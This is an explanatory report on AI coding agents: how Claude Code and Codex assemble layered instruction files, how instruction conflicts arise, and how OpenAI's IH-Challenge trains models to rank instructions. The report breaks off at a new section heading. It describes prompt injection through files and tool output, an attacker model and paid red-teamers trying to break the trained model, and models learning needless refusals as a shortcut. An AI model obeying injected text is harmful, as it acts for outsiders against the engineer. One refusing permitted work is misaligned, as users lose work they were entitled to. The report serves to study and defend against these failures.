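# AI coding agents at work: layered instructions, their risks, and assurance before use

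## Coding agents and the people who instruct them

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read files, edit code and run commands until a software task is complete. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. A person types a request in ordinary language, such as to fix a failing test, and the agent searches the code, changes it, runs the tests and writes a short report of its work. Earlier programming assistants mostly answered questions or suggested snippets, and left the rest to the person.

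That request is only one of the instructions the model receives, and usually a short one. The company that built the tool has also written instructions, and the person's employer, the people who maintain the code, and strangers who published an add-on often have too. The agent's changes to the code depend on all of these instructions together.

Use of coding agents at work has grown fast, though the figures are all self-reported. JetBrains, a company that sells programming tools, draws on its survey of more than 15,000 professional programmers in *AI Coding Agents* (2026). According to a Japanese trade-press report on the survey, ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた* (2026), 90% of respondents used an agent at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used one daily. The share using Claude Code rose from 18% in January to 39%.

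An April 2026 poll by Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, gave a much lower number. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37% of respondents reported daily use at work, up from 14% in 2025. The poll also included students, academics and executives, but that cannot explain the gap, because the share among programmers alone was 40%. The gap probably has more to do with how each survey reached its respondents. JetBrains calls its sample globally representative, while Our World in Data cautions that people who take Stack Overflow's annual survey are not a random sample, since frequent visitors are more likely to see it. The daily share by mid-2026 seems to be somewhere between 40% and 68%.

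The JetBrains survey also asked respondents how much of the code they produced for work in the past month agents had written outright. ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* (2026) reports an average of about 47%. This figure is rough because respondents chose from bands such as 41–60% and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A second piece of software, the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tools the model asks for and applies permissions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as this layer. The cycle between harness and model is much the same across products, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex:

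1. The person types a request.
2. The harness combines the request with other text (standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, details of the machine) and sends the whole to the model.
3. The model returns either a message for the person or a tool call, which is a structured request to open a file, run a command or the like.
4. If the model has returned a tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the result, the tool output, to the end of the text it sent before.
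5. The harness sends the longer text back to the model, and the cycle repeats from step 3, sometimes hundreds of times.
6. When the model returns a message with no tool call, the loop ends. That message is the final report.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" through this cycle. The model first asks to run the test suite, and the output shows three failures. It then asks to read auth.ts and the matching test file. In the third round it edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, which pass. Its fourth reply contains no tool call, only the sentence "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The model chooses each step based on the previous output rather than following a script.

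The code that runs a coding agent can be very short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a bare-bones agent built for teaching and research, whose loop takes 18 lines of Python. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that the tool maker usually writes and that come first in the model's input, is longer, at 33 lines.

### The context window

Models keep nothing from one call to the next, as Valente points out, so the harness has to rebuild and resend the relevant text every time. A rule missing from a call cannot affect that call, except to the extent that training has already taught the model to follow it.

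All of this text has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one call, including its own output. Several current Claude models have windows of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, but long sessions can still fill them. The harness then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with something shorter. Claude Code writes a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. Codex substitutes a list that includes an encrypted item, which the user cannot read.

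The model receives everything in its context window as a single sequence of tokens, including the tool maker's rules, the user's request, the source code and any error message a program has just printed. A comment in a source file can be worded exactly like an instruction.

Labels are what separate them. Each message in the sequence carries a role, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave, defines five:

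- "system", for messages that OpenAI adds;
- "developer", for messages from whoever builds the application, which may be OpenAI itself;
- "user", for input from the person using the application, and also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model";
- "assistant", for the model's own output;
- "tool", for text that a program returns, such as the result of a command.

The application, not the model, sets the role, and OpenAI trains its models to follow the higher-ranked role when instructions conflict. OpenAI last revised the document on August 18, 2026, and its summary of that revision in *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to the roles.

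A message's role indicates how much weight the model should give it, but doesn't reliably identify who wrote it. In Bolin's account of Codex, a person can put their own text in a configuration file and Codex will send it as a developer message, while a note the harness writes about the current folder is sent as a user message.

### Two meanings of "developer"

The *Model Spec* defines a developer as "a customer of the OpenAI API", meaning a company or person who builds an application on OpenAI's models, whereas the word ordinarily means a programmer. Context makes the meaning clear for most applications, but not for coding agents, because the user is a programmer and the "developer" in OpenAI's sense is somebody else, often OpenAI. The *Model Spec* notes that users may be unaware of any developer message and that their goals may differ from those of its author.

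From here on, "engineer" means the person using the coding agent for software work. "Developer rules" are instructions from whoever builds or configures the tool; the engineer did not write them and may not see them. "Developer message" is used in OpenAI's sense, a message whose role ranks above the user's. An "instruction layer" is any one source of instructions, with its own author and place in the model's input.

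### Who writes the instructions, and why

The tool maker writes the system prompt, the descriptions of the built-in tools and the reminders that the harness inserts during a session. It needs one product to work for many customers at a bearable cost. Ark's system prompt, for example, began at 13 lines. Valente then noticed that the model sometimes produced patches for files it had never read, and added a line forbidding this. Commercial prompts presumably grow the same way, one observed failure at a time. But the harness sends the system prompt with every call, so each line adds to the bill, which gives the tool maker a reason to keep the prompt short.

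The engineer's organisation is responsible for the code and the data, so it has reason to want the same limits on every machine. Claude Code supports this with settings at several levels, from organisation-wide policy to personal preference.

Project maintainers are the people responsible for a repository, which holds a project's code and its history. They write project instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads as standing instructions. Maintainers mostly want changes that build and fit the project. *Agent READMEs* studied 2,303 of these files from 1,925 repositories and found that about 70% describe implementation details, 68% the architecture, and 62% the commands that build and run the software. Only 14.5% mention security, and the same share mention performance. The study treats this as a lack of guardrails, which is reasonable, though some projects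 whose files omit security may well handle it in other ways, such as code review.

The engineer writes the request, corrects the agent as it works, and may keep a user-level instruction file with preferences that apply to every project. The engineer wants the agent to do the task as intended and report truthfully what happened.

People who write add-ons also instruct the agent. Some write outside tools, many of which connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other services. Others write skills, which are packaged instructions that the agent loads when a task calls for them. To help the agent use a tool correctly, its author supplies a name and description for the model to read. Anyone who installs the tool also installs that text, which can change later because an MCP server can alter its list of tools during a session. Bolin adds that the Codex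 sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses that commands can reach, does not cover MCP tools, so those tools have to enforce their own limits.

Some instructions have no human author. Claude Code saves notes to itself and loads them at the start of the next session. When the model hands part of a job to a subagent, a second copy with its own context window, the model also writes the subagent's task.

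### What the engineer sees

Most of this text never reaches the engineer's screen. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a session in which an engineer asks Claude Code to fix a login bug, and marks each item as invisible, shown as a single line in the terminal, or fully visible. The token counts are representative values that Anthropic chose, not measurements of one real session.

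| Text in the model's input | Likely author | Tokens | In the terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tool maker | 4,200 | Invisible |
| Notes from earlier sessions | The model | 680 | Invisible |
| Details of the machine and folder | Harness | 280 | Invisible |
| Names of MCP tools | Add-on writers | 120 | Invisible |
| Skill descriptions | Skill writers | 450 | Invisible |
| User-level instruction file | Engineer | 320 | Invisible |
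| Project instruction file | Project maintainers | 1,800 | Invisible |
| The request | Engineer | 45 | In full |
| Contents of auth.ts | Past contributors | 2,400 | One line |
| Extra rules for this part of the code | Project maintainers | 380 | One line |
| Edit to auth.ts | The model | 400 | In full |
| Output of the test run | Test software | 1,200 | One line and the pass count |
| Final report | The model | 400 | In full |

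The items above the request add up to 7,850 tokens, about 174 for each token the engineer typed.

Engineers can inspect some of the material that a coding agent doesn't normally show them. They can open instruction files on disk, and Claude Code has a command that lists what is taking up the context window. It also saves each message, tool call and result to a plain-text log. OpenAI publishes Codex's standing instructions in a public repository, whereas Anthropic tells engineers that they "never see" Claude Code's system prompt. The model's step-by-step reasoning can also be hidden; OpenAI shows at most a summary of it.

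So an engineer may see the effect of a rule without knowing where the rule came from. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Code can add a "Co-Authored-By" line to a commit (a saved set of changes) without being asked. The rule may have come from a reminder that the harness placed in the conversation.

A diff, the line-by-line display of a code change, is stronger evidence than the final report because it shows the change itself, while the report is text that the model wrote about it. Even an accurate report can accompany broken code. In Valente's trial of Ark on ten small maintenance tasks, Ark failed two even though the tests it could run had passed, so a report saying "All tests pass" would have been true both times. One patch raised the wrong kind of error in a case the tests did not cover. The other renamed a function but missed some of the places that used the old name.

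### How layered instructions cause harm

Layered instructions can do damage in three ways, and only one of them needs an attacker.

A legitimate rule can have a bad side effect when combined with another sensible design choice. To save tokens, Ark's system prompt tells the model not to read the same file twice and to work from the earlier result. But Ark resends only the four most recent steps, so the file's text may soon drop out of the model's context while the rule still applies. The rule makes an exception for missing information, but this helps only if the model detects that the text is missing. Valente reports no failure from the rule.

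A rule can also be out of date, or the model can fail to follow it. If a project instruction file names a test command that the maintainers replaced months ago, an agent that follows the file will run the wrong tests. If an engineer says at the start to leave a certain folder alone, compaction may later drop the instruction. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in CLAUDE.md rather than relying on the conversation to preserve them. That helps with forgetting, but it also adds to the instructions that somebody has to keep current.

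An instruction can come from someone with no right to give it. The agent reads web pages, source files and command results, and an outsider may have written any of them. Planting text there so that the model treats it as an instruction is called prompt injection. The *Model Spec* gives tool output no authority by default, and it lists malicious instructions on a website among the ways a model can end up pursuing the wrong goal. But labelling text as tool output protects the engineer only if the model heeds the label. If it doesn't, the harm could be serious, because Claude Code has access to any command that the engineer could run from the same terminal.

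## How a tool assembles its instructions

When an engineer starts a coding agent, the harness searches fixed places on the machine for instruction files. It joins the files it finds, adds its own text and sends the result to the model ahead of the engineer's request. The files it finds depend on the tool, the tool's version and the folder the engineer starts in. Two people who type the same request in the same project can therefore give the model different instructions.

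### Claude Code at session start

In November 2026 Anthropic documented the following search for Claude Code. The system prompt comes first. After it, Claude Code adds files named CLAUDE.md, working from the widest scope to the narrowest:

1. The organisation's file. An administrator can install one file for everybody who uses a machine. On Linux its location is /etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md.
2. The user-level file, ~/.claude/CLAUDE.md, in the engineer's home folder.
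3. Project files. Claude Code checks the folder where the engineer started it and every folder above that one. It orders these files from the top of the disk downwards, so the one closest to the starting folder comes last.
4. Local files. If a folder also holds a CLAUDE.local.md, Claude Code places it right after that folder's CLAUDE.md. Engineers use it for private notes about one project.

Claude Code includes all of these files, and none replaces another. It sends each file whole up to 4 MiB and skips anything larger, though hardly any project will reach that limit. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less well. Claude Code also strips most HTML comments before sending the files, so maintainers can leave each other notes that the model doesn't normally receive.

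A CLAUDE.md file can import other files by path, and those can import more, up to four steps deep. If a project file imports a file from outside the starting folder, Claude Code first asks the engineer for approval, because a colleague may have committed the import.

In Claude Code, instruction files in folders below the starting point load later, once the model reads, writes or edits another file in the same folder. Maintainers can get a similar effect with a rule file that names the paths it applies to, such as all TypeScript files under src/api. Files loaded later have a lower size limit of 40,000 characters in a session with a 200,000-token context window, or 150,000 on recent models with a million-token window. If a file exceeds the limit, the model receives only the start of it and a note to read the rest.

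After compaction, Claude Code immediately rereads the project's root file from disk, but it reloads a subfolder's rules only when the model next accesses a file in that subfolder.

### Codex CLI at session start

Codex CLI is the version of Codex that runs in a terminal. It looks for files named AGENTS.md, and OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* set out its search as follows in June 2026:

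1. Codex looks in the engineer's own Codex folder, normally ~/.codex, for a file named AGENTS.override.md. If that file is missing or empty, it takes AGENTS.md from the same folder.
2. It finds the project root and walks down from there to the folder where the engineer started it. In each folder on the way it takes the first file it finds out of AGENTS.override.md, AGENTS.md and any further names the engineer has configured.
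3. It joins the files from the root down, with blank lines between them.

By default, the root is the folder that contains .git, where the version-control program Git keeps the project's history. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a setting that changes this default.

Codex stops adding instruction files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, unless the engineer raises the limit. It starts at the root, so a long root file leaves less room for later files, and the rules for the folder the engineer is working in are the most likely to be left out. Claude Code's limits apply to each file separately, so one long file doesn't use up another's allowance.

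Codex builds its chain of instruction files once, at launch, and doesn't search below the starting folder. If an engineer starts it at the root, it loads no rules from a payments subfolder, even if it later edits code there. The model could still open that folder's AGENTS.md itself, but the text would then arrive as tool output.

OpenAI uses "override" in two senses. In the first, the harness replaces an AGENTS.md with the AGENTS.override.md beside it, so the model never receives the replaced text. In the second, a file closer to the starting folder "overrides" one further up, but the model receives both. OpenAI predicts that the model will follow the closer file if the two conflict, because its text comes later.

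Anthropic used to make the same prediction. A June 2026 edition of its *How Claude remembers your project* gave project rules "higher priority" than user-level rules because they load later. The November edition drops this claim, and Anthropic now warns that the model may follow either rule if the two conflict. The newer wording is probably the safer guide, for Codex as well, since nothing in the harness forces the model to follow the later text.

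### The text around the files

Both tools send the joined files in a user message, the same role they use for the engineer's request. Anthropic documents this for Claude Code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports it for Codex too, along with the wrapper text each harness puts around the files. Xu and Wu tested Claude Code 2.1.302 and Codex CLI 0.163.0.

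Claude Code's wrapper introduces the files as codebase and user instructions and tells the model to adhere to them, adding: "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written." The Codex wrapper is plainer, with a heading, "AGENTS.md instructions for" followed by the project's path, and a pair of INSTRUCTIONS tags around the text. Both tools put the user-level file before the project file in a single message.

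Anthropic wrote the emphatic sentence, but the model receives it in the user's role, as though the engineer had insisted on every line. The sentence covers every file equally, so a company's security rule gets the same emphasis as a maintainer's indentation preference. If two lines contradict each other, the model can't follow both exactly as written.

Anthropic's documentation for engineers is much milder. It describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee strict compliance. The wrapper is meant to make the model obey, while the documentation describes how well that works. The capital letters may have little effect, because in Xu and Wu's tests Codex followed its files at least as closely without them.

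Ark, the small research agent, has a softer version of the same arrangement. Its system prompt, as Valente prints it, ends by telling the model to follow any workspace instructions in the user prompt "as local guidance for that workspace".

The organisation's file is a CLAUDE.md like the others, so it also arrives in the user's role, no higher than the engineer's personal preferences. An engineer can use a launch option, which Anthropic recommends mainly for scripts, to place text at the level of the system prompt. That text would then have a higher-ranked role than the organisation's file.

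### Tools, skills, memory and reminders

Much instruction text comes from outside instruction files, and some of it comes with tools. When an MCP server connects, such as one that a payment company runs for looking up charges, it sends the harness a list of its tools, with their descriptions and the inputs they accept. The harness passes this list to the model. The server can also supply general instructions for its use.

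Claude Code caps each of these descriptions at 2,048 characters by default, and engineers have been able to change the cap since September 22, 2026, according to the tool's changelog (Anthropic, 2026). The default allows 300 words or more, which gives an author plenty of room to add rules about other things.

The model's input contains only the description of each skill until the engineer calls for the skill or the model judges that it fits the task. Since September 17, Claude Code has also copied the skills and plugins that engineers have enabled on their claude.ai accounts into terminal sessions, unless they opt out, so a choice made in a web browser can now add instructions to a coding session.

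Tools can also share skills. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) presents a standard package for skills and MCP servers, which GitHub published in August with AWS, OpenAI, Microsoft and others. Plugin authors previously had to maintain separate packaging for each agent. Now one package, including any instructions its author puts inside, works in every compatible agent.

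Claude Code sorts the notes it saves for itself into four kinds: facts about the engineer, corrections, ongoing work in the project, and places to find outside information. At the start of a session it loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of the index to these notes, whichever comes first.

Claude Code's memory notes stay on one machine. If an engineer tells it to "always use pnpm, not npm" (two programs that install JavaScript packages), it saves the rule to memory unless the engineer asks it to add the rule to the project's CLAUDE.md. Colleagues' agents won't receive a rule saved only to memory, although the engineer may well think it now applies to the whole project.

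The harness keeps adding text as the session runs. Claude Code wraps notices about background tasks in system-reminder tags. Since September 18, it has also indented a subagent's results under a header so they aren't mistaken for the session's own instructions.

Subagents can also run under fewer rules than the session that started them. Since September 14, engineers and plugin authors have been able to define subagents that start without the user-level, project and local instruction files, although the organisation's file still loads. Subagents usually don't receive the main session's stored memory either.

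### Text the model reads and settings the harness enforces

All of this is text that the model may or may not act on, whereas the harness applies settings whatever the model decides. Anthropic advises organisations to use settings to block commands or file paths and to require a sandbox, and to keep CLAUDE.md for things like code style and reminders about handling data.

Codex has the same division. A March 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a sandbox that the operating system enforces, with network access off by default, and an approval policy that determines when the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI also lets organisations set requirements and defaults centrally. But its guide to AGENTS.md lists instruction files only for the individual engineer and the project, not for the whole organisation. A company that wants a written rule in every Codex session would have to distribute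 it another way, such as by adding it to each repository.

Claude Code's organisation file isn't guaranteed to apply either. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that nobody could exclude it and that organisation-wide instructions would "always apply". But according to the November edition, although engineers can't exclude the file with the setting that skips others, turning off CLAUDE.md loading altogether skips it too, so any instruction a company needs to enforce belongs in the settings.

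Text can still affect the model's behavior where the harness enforces the limit. Claude Code's description of its sandboxed command tool used to list the network addresses that commands could reach. Anthropic removed the list in August 2026 because the model wrongly assumed that every other address was closed. The model now attempts the request, and the engineer can approve the new address.

### One repository, different rules for each agent

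Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and GitHub Copilot have instruction files of their own. Cursor's rules go in a folder named .cursor/rules/ or a file named .cursorrules, and Copilot's go in .github/copilot-instructions.md. A repository that people have used with several tools can contain all of these. If an engineer starts Claude Code or Codex CLI at the root of such a repository, with default settings, the two load different files:

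| File in the repository | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | At session start | No |
| AGENTS.md | No, because a CLAUDE.md exists | At session start |
| payments/CLAUDE.md | When the model works on another file in payments/ | No |
| payments/AGENTS.md | No | Only if the engineer starts in payments/ |
| .cursorrules | No | No |
| .github/copilot-instructions.md | No | No |

Correcting a rule in AGENTS.md changes what Codex does, but Claude Code keeps following the old rule. Claude Code's setup command reads the Cursor and Copilot files and adds the relevant parts to a new CLAUDE.md, which creates another copy that someone has to keep up to date.

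One shared file is easier to maintain than separate ones. Anthropic suggests a CLAUDE.md with a single line that imports AGENTS.md. An engineer can instead add CLAUDE.md to the list of filenames Codex accepts. But Codex takes only the first match in each folder, so it would use CLAUDE.md only in folders that have no AGENTS.md.

Some teams instead make CLAUDE.md a symbolic link to AGENTS.md. This can fail on Windows, where Git may turn the link into an ordinary text file. The engineer's CLAUDE.md then contains a single line naming AGENTS.md instead of the team's instructions.

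Two people using the same tool can end up with different rules. Claude Code has read AGENTS.md only since September 18, 2026, and by default only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the starting folder or above it. Anyone on an older version may be working without the project's rules. A private CLAUDE.local.md also counts, so if an engineer creates one for personal notes, Claude Code stops loading the team's AGENTS.md on that engineer's machine, without affecting anyone else's sessions.

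Engineers can check which instruction files a tool has loaded. In Claude Code, the command "/context all" lists the files loaded at the start. For Codex, OpenAI suggests asking the agent to summarise its current instructions, but the model writes that summary and could leave something out. OpenAI also describes an optional log of the files Codex loaded, which is better evidence than the summary.

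### Example: adding a refund endpoint

Suppose an online shop keeps its code in a folder called shop, with the code that charges customers in shop/payments. The company has a rule against committing secrets such as passwords. One engineer likes short replies. The project's root file contains instructions to write amounts as decimals and explain every change, but the payments folder has a rule to use integer cents.

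The engineer starts Claude Code in shop and types "Add a refund endpoint", meaning an address where other software can request a refund. The model first opens payments/charge.py to see how the existing code handles money. The input now contains the following, in this order, with two conflicts marked A and B. Tool descriptions, skills and stored notes would also be there, but they are left out here because they play no part in the conflicts.

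| | Text | Source | How it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Code's standing instructions | Anthropic | System prompt |
| 2 | The wrapper, with its demand to follow everything exactly | Anthropic | User message |
| 3 | "Never commit secrets." | /etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md | User message |
| 4 | "Reply briefly." (A) | ~/.claude/CLAUDE.md | User message |
| 5 | "Explain every changed file in the final reply." (A) "Write amounts as decimals, such as 19.99." (B) | shop/CLAUDE.md | User message |
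| 6 | "Add a refund endpoint." | The engineer | User message |
| 7 | The code in charge.py, which uses cents | Past contributors | Tool output |
| 8 | "Amounts are integer cents." (B) | shop/payments/CLAUDE.md | Claude Code adds it after the model opens charge.py |

In Conflict A, the engineer's preference conflicts with the maintainers' wish for a record of each change. The model might compromise by writing one short line per file. If it follows the engineer's preference instead, the engineer will have less to check the work against.

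Conflict B could cost a customer money. A person reading both files would probably treat the payments rule as an exception to the general one, and the existing code fits that reading. But neither file contains an explicit exception, and the wrapper gives the root rule the same weight as every other line in its message. If the model follows the root rule and passes 19.99 to a function that expects cents, a customer owed €19.99 gets back about 20 cents, unless the function rejects the number. The maintainers could remove the conflict by stating in the root file that amounts are decimals except in payments, where they are integer cents.

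The payments rule is in the input only because the model opened a file in that folder. If the model had found the charging function's name by searching and written the endpoint elsewhere, the rule might never have loaded. Anthropic does not list searching among the actions that load a subfolder's instruction file.

If the same rules are in AGENTS.md files, which ones Codex loads depends on the directory where the engineer starts it. From shop/payments, Codex loads the engineer's file, then the root file, then the payments file, so the rule about cents comes last. From shop, it loads only the first two. The instructions then no longer contain Conflict B, but this is worse than containing it, because the only written rule about money is the wrong one for this task. The only sign that payments uses cents would be the code itself, which reaches the model as tool output.

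## How models are trained to rank conflicting instructions

In the refund example, the harness gives the model two contradictory rules, and the model has to choose between them. Laboratories train their models to resolve such conflicts by ranking instructions according to their source. Researchers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy. For example, if a system message contains a PIN and forbids revealing it, a model that has learned the hierarchy refuses when a user asks for the PIN.

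Somebody has to decide the order before anyone can train a model on it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published theirs.

### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, replacing the August revision. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganisation around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer the model within the bounds set by both. The new version changes the section on conflicting instructions but doesn't seem to introduce a new system. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

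OpenAI set out the levels in full in the October 2025 edition:

| Level | Where its instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nobody |
| System | The Model Spec, or a system message from OpenAI | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | Developer messages, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | OpenAI; developers can also replace the defaults |
| User | User messages, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | OpenAI and developers; users can also replace the defaults |
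| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Developers and users, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool output, the model's own earlier messages, quoted text | Not applicable |

The model should first collect every instruction that might apply, then drop any that conflicts with a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. An instruction can conflict with the intent of a higher-level instruction as well as its wording.

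OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) groups the root and system levels together as hard rules. These are mostly prohibitions, and OpenAI tries to keep them few because they apply to everybody. The rest of the document is largely defaults, which are the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. A hint from the user can override a guideline. For example, asking for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, such as being truthful. Defaults are useful when, to take one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks only for code and the model has to guess whether they want an explanation or just something that runs.

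In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle on controlling and disclosing side effects, which asked agents to prefer reversible actions and to tell the user about irreversible ones. Infobae reports that the October revision made this a user-level principle. An explicit instruction from the engineer using a coding agent can therefore relax it, as can one from the developer, who is usually the tool maker.

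### When tool output counts as an instruction

A coding agent that gave tool output no authority would be of little use. An engineer who types "follow the steps in CONTRIBUTING.md" has delegated authority to that file. In October 2025, OpenAI went further and allowed models to treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority in some cases, when this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. To apply this rule, a model has to judge the user's purpose, which it can't do from a role label alone.

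*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives an example in which the user's request determines whether the same text is data or a task. A system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the agent only has to report the question. If the user wants the agent to answer new emails, the question becomes a task that conflicts with the system prompt. The same is true of bug reports. "Please remove the retry logic" is data when an engineer asks for a list of open issues, but closer to an instruction when the engineer asks the agent to fix them.

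### Anthropic's ranking

Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is called Claude's constitution. The version published in January 2026 lists three parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, operators (the companies and people who build products on its models) and users. Anthropic wants the model to trust them in roughly that order, but the order isn't strict. The constitution compares an operator to a relatively trusted employer, whose reasonable instructions an employee will follow without being given a reason. As in the Model Spec, instructions inside an email or a tool result are information for the model to consider rather than commands.

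An operator may restrict what the model does for users, but may not turn it against their basic interests. Whatever the operator has written, the model should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and point them to emergency services if a life is at risk. It should refuse to help with clearly illegal acts against users, and it should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. In a coding tool, an operator could forbid changes to a deployment script and keep the reason confidential, but the agent should still tell the engineer that it won't make the change.

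OpenAI's ranking is closer to a procedure, with levels and a rule for ties, while Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. The difference may be narrowing, since CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* likens OpenAI's new emphasis on values to Anthropic's approach.

### From a written order to a trained one

CNA also reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec. OpenAI had explained in March that such gaps arise because it writes the document up to three months ahead of its models, and because no training can cover every situation that will come up in use. A model may also learn to produce the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere.

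In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues recount in *IH-Challenge* (2026) that the original order had only system messages, user messages and tool output. OpenAI later added the developer message between system and user. The usual method since then has been to construct artificial conflicts between instructions and train the model to follow the higher-ranked one.

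*Control Illusion*, a study of six leading models, found that separating system and user prompts was not enough to make the models reliably prioritize system instructions over user instructions, even when the conflict was about simple formatting.

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, treat the problem as reasoning about which instruction should prevail. Their training examples start with instructions that a program can check for compliance, such as a required format, and add a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with them. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI built on a similar idea but criticise this version because they consider some of the underlying tasks hard even without a conflict, and the conflicting messages too fixed and too mild.

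### How IH-Challenge works

Guo and colleagues identify three obstacles to training a model on conflicts:

- A model may fail because the task was too hard, which says nothing about whether it ranked the instructions correctly.
- Many conflicts are matters of opinion, so a second model has to grade the answers, and the model in training may learn to please the grader.
- Refusing everything suspicious is an easy way to score well. If every example with a password in it calls for a refusal, the model can learn to refuse whenever it sees a password.

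They define the behavior they want with sets of responses. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and take the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. Let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

Suppose the system message requires valid JSON, a structured data format, and the user asks for three city names. A response can satisfy both instructions, so the model must follow both. If the user instead asks for plain prose, no response can satisfy both, so the model must follow only the system message.

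The formula doesn't cover two contradictory instructions in the same role. Taken literally, it leaves Cᵢ empty, so the model would ignore everything that role asked for, including the task. Guo and colleagues supply the missing rule in a prompt they wrote for a monitoring model, which says that the later instruction prevails.

Each training task has a higher-ranked message, a blank for the lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that grades the response. The tasks are deliberately easy. Some impose a single rule, such as including the word "kiwi", and others combine two to six rules. A third kind asks the model to extract something from a message, such as the last city mentioned, and print it in a strict format. The fourth kind penalizes needless refusals. For example, the system message might include a password and say that it isn't confidential, in which case the model fails if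 it refuses to reveal the password.

A language model drafts the tasks, the graders, and sample responses, some that should pass and some that should fail. The researchers keep a task only if its grader sorts the samples correctly, and then review it by hand. The grader works whatever text goes into the blank because it checks only the higher-ranked instructions.

During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails fills the blank in the prompt. It writes a message, tries it on the current version of the model in training, and revises it until the response fails or the attacker runs out of attempts. The attacker never changes, but its messages become harder because the model it has to get past keeps improving. The model in training then answers the finished prompt several times, and training makes the passing answers more likely. Guo and colleagues mix in ordinary tasks, such as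 writing and tool use, so that the model doesn't lose those skills.

### What the training changed

OpenAI applied this to GPT-5-Mini. Average robustness, roughly how often the model kept to the higher-ranked instructions, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 benchmarks. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behavior on OpenAI's production tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The average hides some unevenness:

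| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer message against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System message against developer message | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Share of chats preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

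For an engineer, the developer–user row matters most. When the engineer's instructions conflict with those of the company that configured the tool, the trained model follows the company more reliably than it did before training. OpenAI counts this as an improvement, and it is one when the user is hostile. Most engineers are not hostile, so how much they benefit depends on the company's rules.

Guo and colleagues describe the two losses at the bottom of the table as slight. The losses could be worth accepting, but five or six points is half the average gain in robustness.

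Training without the tasks that penalize refusal produced a worse model, though a laboratory that measured only obedience to the higher-ranked instruction would have chosen it. Its robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7% instead of 94.1%, but its score for avoiding needless refusals was 0.831 instead of 0.950, and its helpfulness on the safety tests was 0.613 instead of 0.773.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, usually offering a shared bounty of $510 for each combination of model and task type. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. A second check on each response reduced this to 7.1%. When the researchers trained another model specifically to attack the finished one, the attacking model's success rate kept rising. The perfect score on the internal injection test came from a fixed set of attacks,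 so it does not show that the model is immune to injection.

These tasks are also a long way from software work. The next section covers tests in real coding workspaces.

### Conflicts between whole tasks

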